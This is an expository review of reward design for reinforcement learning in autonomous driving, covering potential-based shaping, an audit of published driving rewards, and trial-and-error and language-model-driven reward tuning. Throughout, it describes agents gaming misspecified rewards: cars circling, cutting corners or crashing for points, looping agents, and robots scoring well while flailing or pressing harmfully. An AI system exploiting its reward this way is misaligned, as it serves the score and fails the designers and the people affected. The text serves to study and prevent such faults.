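Shaping can fail even when the potential is the true value of every state. Müller and Kudenko tested such a potential in a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent had to cross from one corner to the other. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but didn't converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Under this potential, the best action earns exactly zero and every other action earns less, so an agent whose Q-values start at 1 keeps trying untested actions, and one whose Q-values start at −1 can settle on the first mediocre action it tries.

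The researchers could correct such mismatches by adding a constant to the potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged. They tested this with a neural network on Mountain Car, a practice task in which a car must build up speed in a valley to climb out. The agent receives a 1-point penalty at each step, and the potential was the car's speed. Lowering the potential by 100 adds 1 point per step, as in the parked-car example, and here that cancels the penalty. The agents learned the best policies with this shift, and could not solve the task reliably with most of the others.

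Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the closest test to the driving studies, since they trained with PPO and gave the agent only a limited view. In one task the agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a line of lava, and touching the lava ended the episode. They compared the plain reward for arriving with two potentials, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. With ten runs for each reward and the wider of two views, the average success rates over training were:

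| Reward | Success rate over training | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrival only | 56% | 23% |
| Arrival plus straight-line potential | 45% | 53% |
| Arrival plus shortest-path potential | 84% | 29% |
| Arrival plus bonus for approaching, no charge for retreating | 0% | 8% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the gap. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, since the difference from the plain reward was well within the variation between runs. This supports measuring a car's progress along the road rather than by straight-line distance.

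The deaths happen because the potential is set to zero at the end of every episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava immediately earned 0.5 points of straight-line shaping, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and arriving earn the same discounted shaping reward, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned what it loses by dying. A driving reward shaped this way would probably have the same problem, because a crash at the start of the 1,000-metre route immediately earns 100 points.

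The bonus in the last row uses the same straight-line distances but never takes points back. The agents learned to go in loops and did not learn to reach the goal in any of the 20 runs across two tasks.

The correct formula did not always prevent looping either. In an easier task with a wall instead of lava and a narrower view, three of ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, though all ten with the plain reward did. The failed agents collected more raw reward by running out of time than they would have by arriving, which suggested that the bonus for standing still caused the failures. But two of ten agents still failed when the researchers shifted the potential to penalize standing still, and the researchers don't know why.

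*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains the potential from a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving it during training. The guarantee still holds when the potential changes, provided each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and adds the new state's potential as it was when the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma warns that an algorithm that learns from stored experience can violate this condition by updating only one of the two potentials.

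### A wrong true reward stays wrong

The theorem preserves the best policy under $R$, even if nobody wants that policy. On the invented route with its original weights, the circling car outscored the finishing car by 300 to 150. Adding the potential, with zero at every episode end, changes the scores to 400 and 250, so the circling car still scores higher. *medR* (2026), a study of rewards for medical treatment, states that the guarantee is useful only if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour.

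Driving researchers rarely have such a base reward. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards in detail, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.

### Which driving terms fit the form?

A progress term comes closest to meeting the condition. If it rewards metres gained along the route and penalises metres lost, it is already a difference of potentials, and the designer only has to include γ and set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Small changes can break this property, though. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* multiplies the distance reward by an indicator of correct driving direction. If that indicator is zero for a car going the wrong way, as the notation suggests, the car can drive back without penalty and be rewarded for the same metres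 again. The same fault ruined learning in the lava experiment.

One-time checkpoint bonuses can't be collected in a loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) cautions that they can still change which drive scores best. At 10 points per checkpoint, a car that crashes after five checkpoints keeps 50 points. To keep the bonuses from changing the best policy, the designer would define Φ as 10 times the number of checkpoints passed and take the points back when the episode ends.

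The usual speed term can't be a difference of potentials, because a car circling at constant speed returns to the same state with more reward each time. Using speed itself as the potential, as in Mountain Car, adds reward for accelerating and subtracts the same amount for braking. This may help an agent start moving early in training, but it no longer favours a fast drive over a slow one. If the car has a destination, a progress term works better.

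Penalties for distance from the lane centre can also change the best policy, since they accumulate for as long as the car is off-centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that rewarding closeness to the centre helps a car learn quickly to stay on track, but combining this with safety rewards can leave the car driving slowly behind other vehicles. The penalty can be rewritten to depend on changes in distance. Suppose it is 2 points per second for each metre off-centre. A car that spends ten seconds 1.5 metres to one side loses 30 points. If Φ is instead −2 times the distance in metres, the car loses 3 points on moving out and, without discounting, regains 3 on moving back. A racing car could then take the inside of a corner without losing points overall. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same conversion for a walking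 robot, replacing a reward for how well it tracks a target with a reward for improvement. The conversion is wrong if staying in the lane matters for its own sake, because then the penalty belongs in the true reward.

A time penalty built from a potential does not favor faster drives. With γ = 0.99, a constant potential of 100 gives −1 per step, but the potential has to drop to zero when the car arrives, so the term is −100 on the last step. The discounted total is then −100 however long the drive takes. Müller and Kudenko note more generally that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes can end. A designer who wants the car to arrive sooner therefore has to put time in the true reward and choose its weight relative to the crash penalty.

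## What flaws do published driving rewards share?

The main evidence comes from an audit of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, which Knox and colleagues released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They took every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues and added some from autonomous driving venues. They then arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for closer study. Only one of the ten fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, the auditors had to write to the papers' authors for the missing details.

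They developed eight sanity checks for a reward function, each of which looks for a particular problem:

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward includes hints about how to drive, and the designer has no good reason to think that they leave the best policy unchanged.
2. Wrong order: people agree that one drive is better than another, but the worse drive has the higher return.
3. Wrong risk: a car can score better than a parked one while crashing more often than people would accept.
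4. Learnable loopholes: trained cars keep doing something undesirable because it increases their return.
5. Missing attributes: the reward leaves out an outcome that matters, such as the passengers' experience.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms measure the same outcome. If one penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, a dented bumper counts twice.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designer tuned the reward after watching trained agents.
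8. Incomplete description: the paper omits details that a reader would need to reconstruct the task.

Failing any of the first five checks is a fault, but failing any of the last three is only a warning. In the preprint, Knox and colleagues also treated missing attributes as a warning.

### Hints and missing outcomes

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, such as rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or for steering anything but straight ahead. Four did not, and two were debatable. One of the debatable rewards favours the right-hand lane when it is free, which is a legal duty in some US states but not in others. Shaping terms are harmful in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is behaving erratically.

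Eight of the thirteen papers were among the ten studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only Jaritz and colleagues, whose racing car kept to the middle of the track, discussed the harm it did. Three reported the return their policies achieved. In the other five, it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that penalized collisions too little.

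Knox and colleagues checked for missing attributes against a list of outcomes that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. All ten rewards lacked at least one. This finding is weaker than the others. They call the exercise highly subjective, because someone has to decide whether, say, a penalty for acceleration also covers fuel.

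### A crash halfway against a parked car

For the second check, the auditors compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They chose these two drives because almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

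Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* illustrates the problem with a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point for crashing. A car that completes all four stretches and crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0. The published rewards have more terms, but most of them also rank crashing above staying parked. The table identifies each reward by its paper's first author, and all returns are undiscounted.

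| Paper | Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chen, 2019 | Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Dosovitskiy, 2017 | CARLA towns | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Jaritz, 2018 | Rally game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang, 2018 | CARLA towns | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min, 2019 | Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Toromanoff, 2020 | CARLA towns | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang, 2020 | CARLA towns | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
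| Cai, 2019 | Driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Isele, 2018 | Junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(The journal article prints −515.71 for Cai's crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The article's own formula gives −2,342, and its later results for this reward match that figure.)

In most of the seven rewards, progress or speed earns so much that the collision penalty hardly matters. Liang's car earns 600 points per second at 60 km/h, so the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian equals what it earns in a sixth of a second. The Dosovitskiy reward, which came with the original CARLA release, gives 1 point per metre of progress. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as the auditors describe it, the reward subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, the equivalent of 0.02 millimetres of progress. Wang's reward instead penalises standing still too heavily.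 A parked car loses about 10 points per second, mainly for not matching its desired speed, so standing still for five seconds is as bad as a collision.

The rally game is a special case, since nobody expects a racing game to meet road safety standards. Six of the other eight rewards fail. The auditors didn't calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but they thought a similar proportion would fail.

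In all nine rewards, arriving scores higher than crashing, so a car gains by avoiding a collision if it can still finish its journey. The fault matters when the safe choice is to stop or not to set out. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of an obstacle blocking the road, where a time penalty makes a long enough wait score worse than ramming the obstacle.

### How often can the car crash?

Cai's and Isele's rewards rank the crash below the parked car, but a real journey has only some chance of ending in a crash. The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. If a fraction $p$ of drives arrive and the rest crash halfway, the two are equal when

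$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where each $G$ is the return of that kind of drive. Rearranging gives the number of successful drives per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{park}}}$$

Suppose arriving scores 100, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −50. The ratio is 50/100, or one successful drive for every two crashes, so $p$ is 1/3. On a one-kilometre route, that is half a kilometre of successful driving per crash, plus the half kilometre the car covered before crashing. A car that crashes once per kilometre therefore scores the same on average as a parked one, and a car that crashes less often scores higher.

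About five successful drives offset one crash in Isele's reward, and about 25 do in Cai's. The routes are only about 20 and 40 metres long, so the break-even rates are one crash per 0.11 kilometres for Isele and one per 1.02 kilometres for Cai.

For comparison, the auditors estimated how often a drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States crashes, using police-reported collisions for that age group and assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. Under Cai's reward, the stricter of the two, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as this teenager and still match the score of a parked car. Under all nine rewards, a car could crash as often as the teenager and score at least as well as a parked car. The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor bumps, and crowds and junctions are harder than an average kilometre of road, but these differences are unlikely to explain a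 factor of 2,000.

Requiring a million kilometres per crash on the one-kilometre route means requiring nearly a million successful drives for each crash. If arrival is still worth 100 points, the return for a crash would have to be about −100 million.

That number looks less absurd in money than it does next to 100 points for arriving. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in a currency, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. They note that the US Department of Transportation already values a statistical life in dollars, at 11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth 10 dollars, a crash that kills one person cancels out the value of about 1.2 million trips.

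### Would the car ever move?

The obvious objection is that, as on the invented route, a penalty this large would teach a beginner to stay parked.

*DriveMind* (2025) gives some evidence that this happens. It compares its own method with fourteen other reward methods, including one that uses only penalties. Policies trained on that reward with PPO ended up at nearly zero speed, but this mainly shows that a car needs some reward for progress, which doesn't contradict the audit. Another of the rewards is more relevant to the objection, because its large safety penalties often made the car overly cautious.

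To get around the problem, Knox and colleagues suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or starting training with a small collision weight and increasing it to its true value as the car improves. In the second approach, the reduced weight is a temporary form of shaping, and the true reward never changes. They argue that no fixed, lenient weight can be right, because its effect depends on how well the car currently drives. If arrival is worth 100 points and parking 0, a car that crashes on half its drives gains by driving only if the crash penalty is below 100 points. For a car that crashes on one drive in 10,000, the limit is nearly a million points.

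This answer is plausible, but the audit contains no experiment to support it and lists such a demonstration as future work. A weight that rises to 100 million would also make learning erratic, since nearly every batch of drives from a good policy would contain no crash, and a rare batch would contain an enormous loss. Some algorithms avoid such swings by clipping rewards to a narrow range, but Knox warns about this too, with the example of a collision penalty of a million points and a reward of one point for arriving. Clipping them to between −1 and 1 makes the two equal in size. If a parked car scores 0, driving then scores the same as staying parked when the car crashes once per 1.5 routes.

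### Assumptions and later rewards

The audit covers few papers, all from before 2021, and its returns depend on assumed speeds, route lengths and time limits. The auditors expected that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall picture, but they can change the result for a single reward. In the Wang calculation, the parked car loses thousands of points because its desired speed stays at 60 km/h. But the agent itself raises or lowers that speed in steps. If it can lower the speed almost to zero, the same formula gives the parked car about 2,300 points. The reward would then pass the crash-versus-idle test but have a worse problem, because the car would earn more by staying parked than by arriving.

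Rules outside the reward function also affect how much a behavior earns. Delavari and colleagues list eleven CARLA papers that end an episode when the car has stood still for too long, often after 30 to 60 seconds. For Toromanoff's reward, the auditors assumed that such a rule ends the episode after ten seconds, so the parked car earns only 25 points. If it could stand for just over four minutes, it would earn more than the car that crashes.

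No later audit appears to repeat these calculations on newer papers, but the checks are easy to apply to individual rewards. Under MetaDrive's default reward, a car that crashes halfway along a 600-metre route earns about 295 points, and a parked car earns none. The reward used by Jaeger and colleagues, which has a deliberately small collision penalty, also fails, giving 49 points for a crash halfway.

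*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and, for a collision, subtracts up to 3 points plus 0.1 times the car's speed. If speed is in metres per second, a crash at 10 metres per second under the highest penalty setting subtracts 4 points. Counting only these two terms and assuming that a collision ends the drive, a crash scores lower than staying parked, but driving breaks even with staying parked at one crash per 4.5 routes.

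Many newer rewards come from a trained model instead of a hand-written formula. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, distinguishes these learned rewards from rewards computed from rules and driving metrics. The second and third checks still work for learned rewards because they only require a score for each drive.

### Making the checks easier to use

Abouelazm and colleagues described the eight checks as the only framework they had found for validating a driving reward, but objected that the checks are hard to carry out by hand, because no engineer can go through every situation in a complex domain where a reward might encourage bad driving. The researchers suggested starting from software that automatically generates dangerous traffic scenarios.

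*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes another kind of automation. The designer builds a simplified model of the car and its reward, and a program called a model checker searches the model for violations of a stated property. One example is that no part of the reward may increase once the situation is unsafe. If the program finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it, and the designer can correct the reward before training begins. The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the model represents the car and its reward.

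Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the second and third checks into a score. A person ranks several drives, or gambles between drives, and the score measures how closely that ranking matches the ranking by expected return, from −1 for the exact reverse to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose arriving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and most people would agree with the reward on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

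With access to this score, 11 practitioners in a study picked rewards that trained good policies 41 per cent more often. The task was a simple test problem unrelated to driving. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) then tested the score with people adjusting rewards themselves. With the score, their final rewards produced more successful policies and they reported a 30 per cent lower mental workload, but they still went through 40 rounds of changes.

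## Why does tuning a reward to fix observed behaviour overfit?

Few designers calculate their weights. Most choose a reward, train an agent, change the reward to improve the behaviour they saw, and repeat until they are satisfied. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. In the driving papers they audited, all eight teams that described their process had worked this way, adjusting the weights or terms of a weighted sum until the algorithm learned an acceptable policy. The habit extends beyond driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

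Knox and colleagues object to trial and error partly because the reward defines the problem, and a designer shouldn't change the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. They also object on practical grounds that the adjustments may overfit. A model overfits when it matches the examples used to build it but does badly on new ones. Similarly, a designer can adjust a reward until one agent drives well in one setting, without knowing how the reward will work anywhere else.

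They do accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, which helps the agent learn but doesn't define the task. They also accept changes to the true reward if watching an agent changes the designer's view of which outcomes matter. For example, watching a car that brakes late but never crashes might remind the designer that late braking frightens passengers. Adding a measure of passenger experience would then correct the reward, but raising the lane penalty because the car wobbled in one corner would not.

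### From one bend to the next

Suppose the engineer on the invented route goes back to a time penalty of 3 points per second, with a penalty of 5 points per second off the road and a reward of 0.1 points per metre driven. At 20 metres per second, cutting across the horseshoe bend (30 metres of grass instead of 90 metres of road) scores 4.5 points less than following the road. The car follows the road, and the engineer considers the problem solved.

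The next track has a hairpin that is also 90 metres long, but only 10 metres of grass separate its ends. A car that cuts across drives 80 metres less, which loses 8 points, and spends half a second on the grass, which loses another 2.5. But it saves 4 seconds, which gains 12 points. The shortcut gains 1.5 points overall, so the same weights now reward it.

For a bend of length $L$, a shortcut of $d$ metres across grass and a road penalty of $w$ points per second, the gain at this speed is

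$$0.05\,\big[(L-d) - w\,d\big]$$

Cutting therefore gains points whenever the car saves more than $w$ metres of driving for each metre of grass it crosses. It saves 2 metres per metre of grass at the horseshoe and 8 at the hairpin, so a penalty of $w = 5$ deters cutting only at the horseshoe, while $w = 9$ deters it at both. But if another track has a hairpin with 120 metres of road around the same 10 metres of grass, the car saves 11 metres per metre of grass, and cutting gains points again.

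Hyper-local tuning means changing a reward term or weight to correct a fault seen in one place, on one track or in one training run. Adding a 10-point checkpoint at the top of the first hairpin would be an especially local example. Cutting that hairpin would then lose the car 8.5 points, but the reward would still favour cutting every hairpin without such a checkpoint.

One repair can also undo another. To stop the car driving in circles, the engineer could replace the speed term with 0.1 points per metre gained along the route. A car that cuts the horseshoe rejoins the route 90 metres further on, so it keeps the 6 points it used to lose. With the road penalty at 5, the shortcut now gains 1.5 points instead of losing 4.5.

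### The agent is part of the setting

A fix can fail on the same bend if the car drives at a different speed. At 4 metres per second, cutting the horseshoe saves 15 seconds, which is worth 45 points under the original weights. The car loses 37.5 points for time on the grass and 6 for distance, so it gains 1.5 points overall. Weights tuned on a fast policy can therefore reward a slow one for cutting the corner. A reward can also overfit to the learning algorithm, the length of training and the hyperparameters (settings an engineer chooses before training, such as how far each update moves the policy), because all of these affect the policy's speed.

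Training length is a particular problem because full training runs are expensive. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically judge candidate rewards on short runs, then train the final policy for longer. Some early faults disappear with further training alone, as waiting at green lights did in many CARLA runs, so a term added to correct one may serve no purpose. Short runs can also miss faults that appear only once an agent is capable enough, like the blocked slip road in the traffic experiment.

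Tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes a reward with PPO and then compares PPO with another algorithm on that reward, PPO has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

Booth and colleagues measured how much the best reward depends on the agent, using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps it spends fed. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

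The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents accumulated during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. For comparisons between algorithms, which take more computing time, they used 107 rewards written by people. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of settings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. A2C and DDQN are two other deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

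| Settings compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

The other three pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and −0.01, so knowing that a reward worked well with one algorithm barely helped predict whether it would work with another.

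The correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each ranking rests on ten runs per reward, and random differences between runs push a rank correlation towards zero. A new discount factor also changes what the agent tries to maximise, so some disagreement is expected. But the extreme cases held up when the researchers repeated them. One reward subtracted 1 point in three of the four states and added 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty. In 1,000 further runs, agents averaged between 87,000 and 102,000 fed steps out of 400,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

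In five of the six comparisons between algorithms, the best reward differed between the two. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the true score as their reward, 1 point for each fed step.

### Thirty designers at work

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards for this task. The 30 participants came from four US research universities and had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters, and would earn a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. They had to train at least three agents, and the positions of the food and water changed at random each time.

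Participants tried about four different reward functions on average. All but one participant added hints, such as points for not being thirsty, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score.

The rewards often failed outside the easy cases. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 had the correct best policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point for being fed and not thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to fetch both food and water when the walk between them was short, but to stay hungry and collect the half point when it was long. Changing the algorithm cannot fix this fault, because the wrong behaviour earns the most reward.

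To look for overfitting to algorithms, the researchers retrained all the rewards from the 22 participants who had tried several and whose final choice was correct at least in the easy layouts. They used standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Fifteen of the 22 had discarded a reward that clearly outperformed their final one with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031. This definition of overfitting is lenient, since a large difference under a single algorithm is enough. Even so, the participants' final choices poorly predicted which of their rewards would work for somebody else.

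The most common cause of incorrect rewards was giving each state a number to match how good it was. While working, 83 per cent of participants described rewards this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant assigned 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty and −1 to being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, which earns 0.3 points at every step, even though the order of the states looks reasonable. The speed term on the invented route has the same fault.

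The study covers one simple task with an agreed true score. Driving has no such score, and its rewards have more terms and harder trade-offs, so there is little reason to expect designers to do better there. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward to define the problem and another that designers can tune freely as a setting of the learning algorithm.

### Reading a tuned weight as evidence

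An agent normally applies its reward everywhere, including in situations the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only in the environments the designer wrote it for.

In the shortcut example, with a time penalty of 3, any road penalty above 2 keeps the car on the road at the horseshoe. If the engineer tested only there, choosing 5 is evidence that leaving the road is worse than 2 points per second, but not that 5 is right and 9 is wrong. At the hairpin, only a penalty above 8 deters the shortcut, so a car that takes the 5 literally will cut the corner. A car that considers every penalty consistent with the horseshoe can account for the possibility that the shortcut is very bad, and stay on the road.

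In the formal version, $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ for the weights that would express the true intention, and $M$ for the environment used in the design. The model assumes that designers tend to choose weights that produce good behaviour in $M$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, V_{w^*}(\tilde w, M)\big)$$

Here $V_{w^*}(\tilde w, M)$ is the average true reward an agent earns in $M$ if it follows the written weights, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. The written weights affect the result only through the behaviour they produce in $M$, so penalties of 5 and 9 count as the same evidence if both keep the car on the road there.

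The researchers tested the idea in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target quickly and avoid grass. The designer's environment contained only dirt, grass and targets, but 5 per cent of the test environment was lava, which the reward did not mention. Robots that optimised the reward as written often drove through the lava. Other robots sampled many plausible reward weights and chose the route that did best under the worst of them. They entered lava much less often, even when they had no lava sensor and received only unfamiliar measurements from it. They did worse when a classifier had already labelled every square as a known type of terrain, because it could mistake lava for a target.

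A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. On a public road, where new situations are common, a car that did this might stop far too often. The method also requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards, and it works poorly if none of the candidates resembles the true one. The experiments used small grids and simulated designers.

### One environment at a time

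The same model can combine several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) note that changing a reward to fix behaviour in one environment often breaks behaviour in another. They let designers write a separate reward for each environment, then infer the common reward that best explains them all. An engineer could use a road penalty of 5 for the horseshoe and 9 for the hairpin, and the inference would favour values above 8.

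The study tested designing a separate reward for each environment, with 30 people working on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Separate design took 51 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all environments at once. On new environments, it also reduced regret, the shortfall from the best possible true reward, by 70 per cent. Its regret was still lower when the same inference was applied to the jointly designed rewards, so the benefit did not come from the inference alone.

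In further tests, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, it was about as good as joint design. It saved significant time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. The researchers also showed participants the path the robot should take, which made their task easier than that of a real driving engineer, who has to decide the path as well as design the reward.

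Neither method helps with environments nobody thought to include. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that proposes such environments. After each revision, the program keeps a range of rewards that fit the designer's choices so far and searches for the environment that would best distinguish among them. The current reward often fails in these environments. For the engineer who had tested only the horseshoe, the program would probably propose something like the hairpin.

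In the test task, a car had to merge into the left lane of a simplified motorway among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six terms, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to better rewards than either randomly chosen environments or those that looked hardest, meaning those with the most obstacles near the car. One useful proposal was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash.

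Fourteen robotics experts then took part in a study with four rounds of design. The rewards they wrote with the program's help led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, in environments held back for testing. Some proposed environments exposed subtler faults, including near misses that broke none of the seven rules used to count violations, so a search based only on those rules would have overlooked them. But the method needs a planner that can quickly find the best drive for each candidate reward. How to make it work when every candidate needs a full reinforcement learning run remains an open question.

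Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, keep the original reward and learn a correction to it. A user watches the partly trained agent, marks stretches of unwanted behaviour and explains what was wrong. A neural network learns to recognise similar stretches, and training continues with a penalty for them. In one of the three test tasks, motorway driving, the reward had no penalty for changing lanes, and the feedback marked any stretch with more than two lane changes in five steps. The method corrected the behaviour, but the feedback came from a program that applied this rule consistently, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the method handles a person's uneven judgements. Someone also still has to choose the weight of the penalty.

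### Letting language models run the loop

Language models can now write reward code, read the results of training and revise the code without a human designer. This makes trial and error much easier, but it could also produce overfitted rewards faster.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write rewards for a realistic racing game. They gave it a description of the game's data and one instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The model wrote ten rewards per round, each a weighted sum whose weights it chose. The system trained agents on five of them, and a second model compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, to select the best. A person commented on the selected agent, and the language model used the comments to write the next ten rewards.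 Each search lasted four rounds.

The researchers compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward written by experts. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time off the course or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The table gives the results of ten searches for each version of the system.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
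|---|---:|---:|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full system replaced much expert work, but it needed the human comments. Without them, performance tended to worsen in later rounds, and most final agents broke the limits on contact or leaving the course. The researchers included time off the course in their test because they had seen some agents gain an advantage from illegal shortcuts, the same fault as on the invented hairpin.

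These results don't show whether the rewards overfit, because Ma and colleagues designed the rewards, and trained and tested the agents, on one track with one car. A reward overfitted to that track would be most likely to fail on a different one. They selected rewards after runs of 300 epochs (an epoch is 6,000 training steps) and trained the final agents for 1,500 epochs. The final agents succeeded, which is some evidence that the selected rewards still worked with longer training.

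*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduces BIRD, a broader benchmark of automated design that runs different versions of the loop under equal conditions. Its tasks involve simulated robots that walk, handle objects or assist a patient, so its results apply to driving only by analogy.

The researchers tested 30 design choices for the loop, many from published methods and some of their own, and found that only four clearly helped:

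- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback given to the language model
- judging candidate rewards by task success
- including a history of four turns in the prompt

Most of the others had small or uncertain effects. Further rounds also brought diminishing returns, probably because the models mainly adjusted coefficients in a weighted sum and seldom changed its structure. Ma and colleagues had seen something similar in Gran Turismo, where nearly all the generated rewards closely matched the best one after their weights were retuned.

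Some evidence suggests that tuning on a few cases doesn't always overfit. BIRD tuned the design procedure itself, trying 24 configurations on four object-handling tasks. A variant of the tuned procedure outperformed all the earlier methods in the comparison across 21 tasks, and still did when every task used in development was excluded. BIRD could check this because it had kept other tasks aside, and designers of driving rewards could do the same with tracks and towns.

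High scores did not guarantee good behaviour, though. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated how natural their movements were. On the humanoid robot tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking and crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with flailing limbs. To check whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward. There were only two raters, but they agreed almost completely on these videos.

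How much an automated loop can improve a reward is thus limited by how well it measures success. On a task where a robot scratches a patient's arm, one policy scored well while pressing with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A person or model judging from video can't easily see force, and may not easily see a car's grip on a wet road either.

### Scoring a reward against ranked drives

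A designer can find some of these faults before training by checking the reward against drives that people have already ranked. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a person's ranking agrees with the reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The designer can recompute it after every weight change, whereas judging a change by the agent's behaviour takes a new training run.

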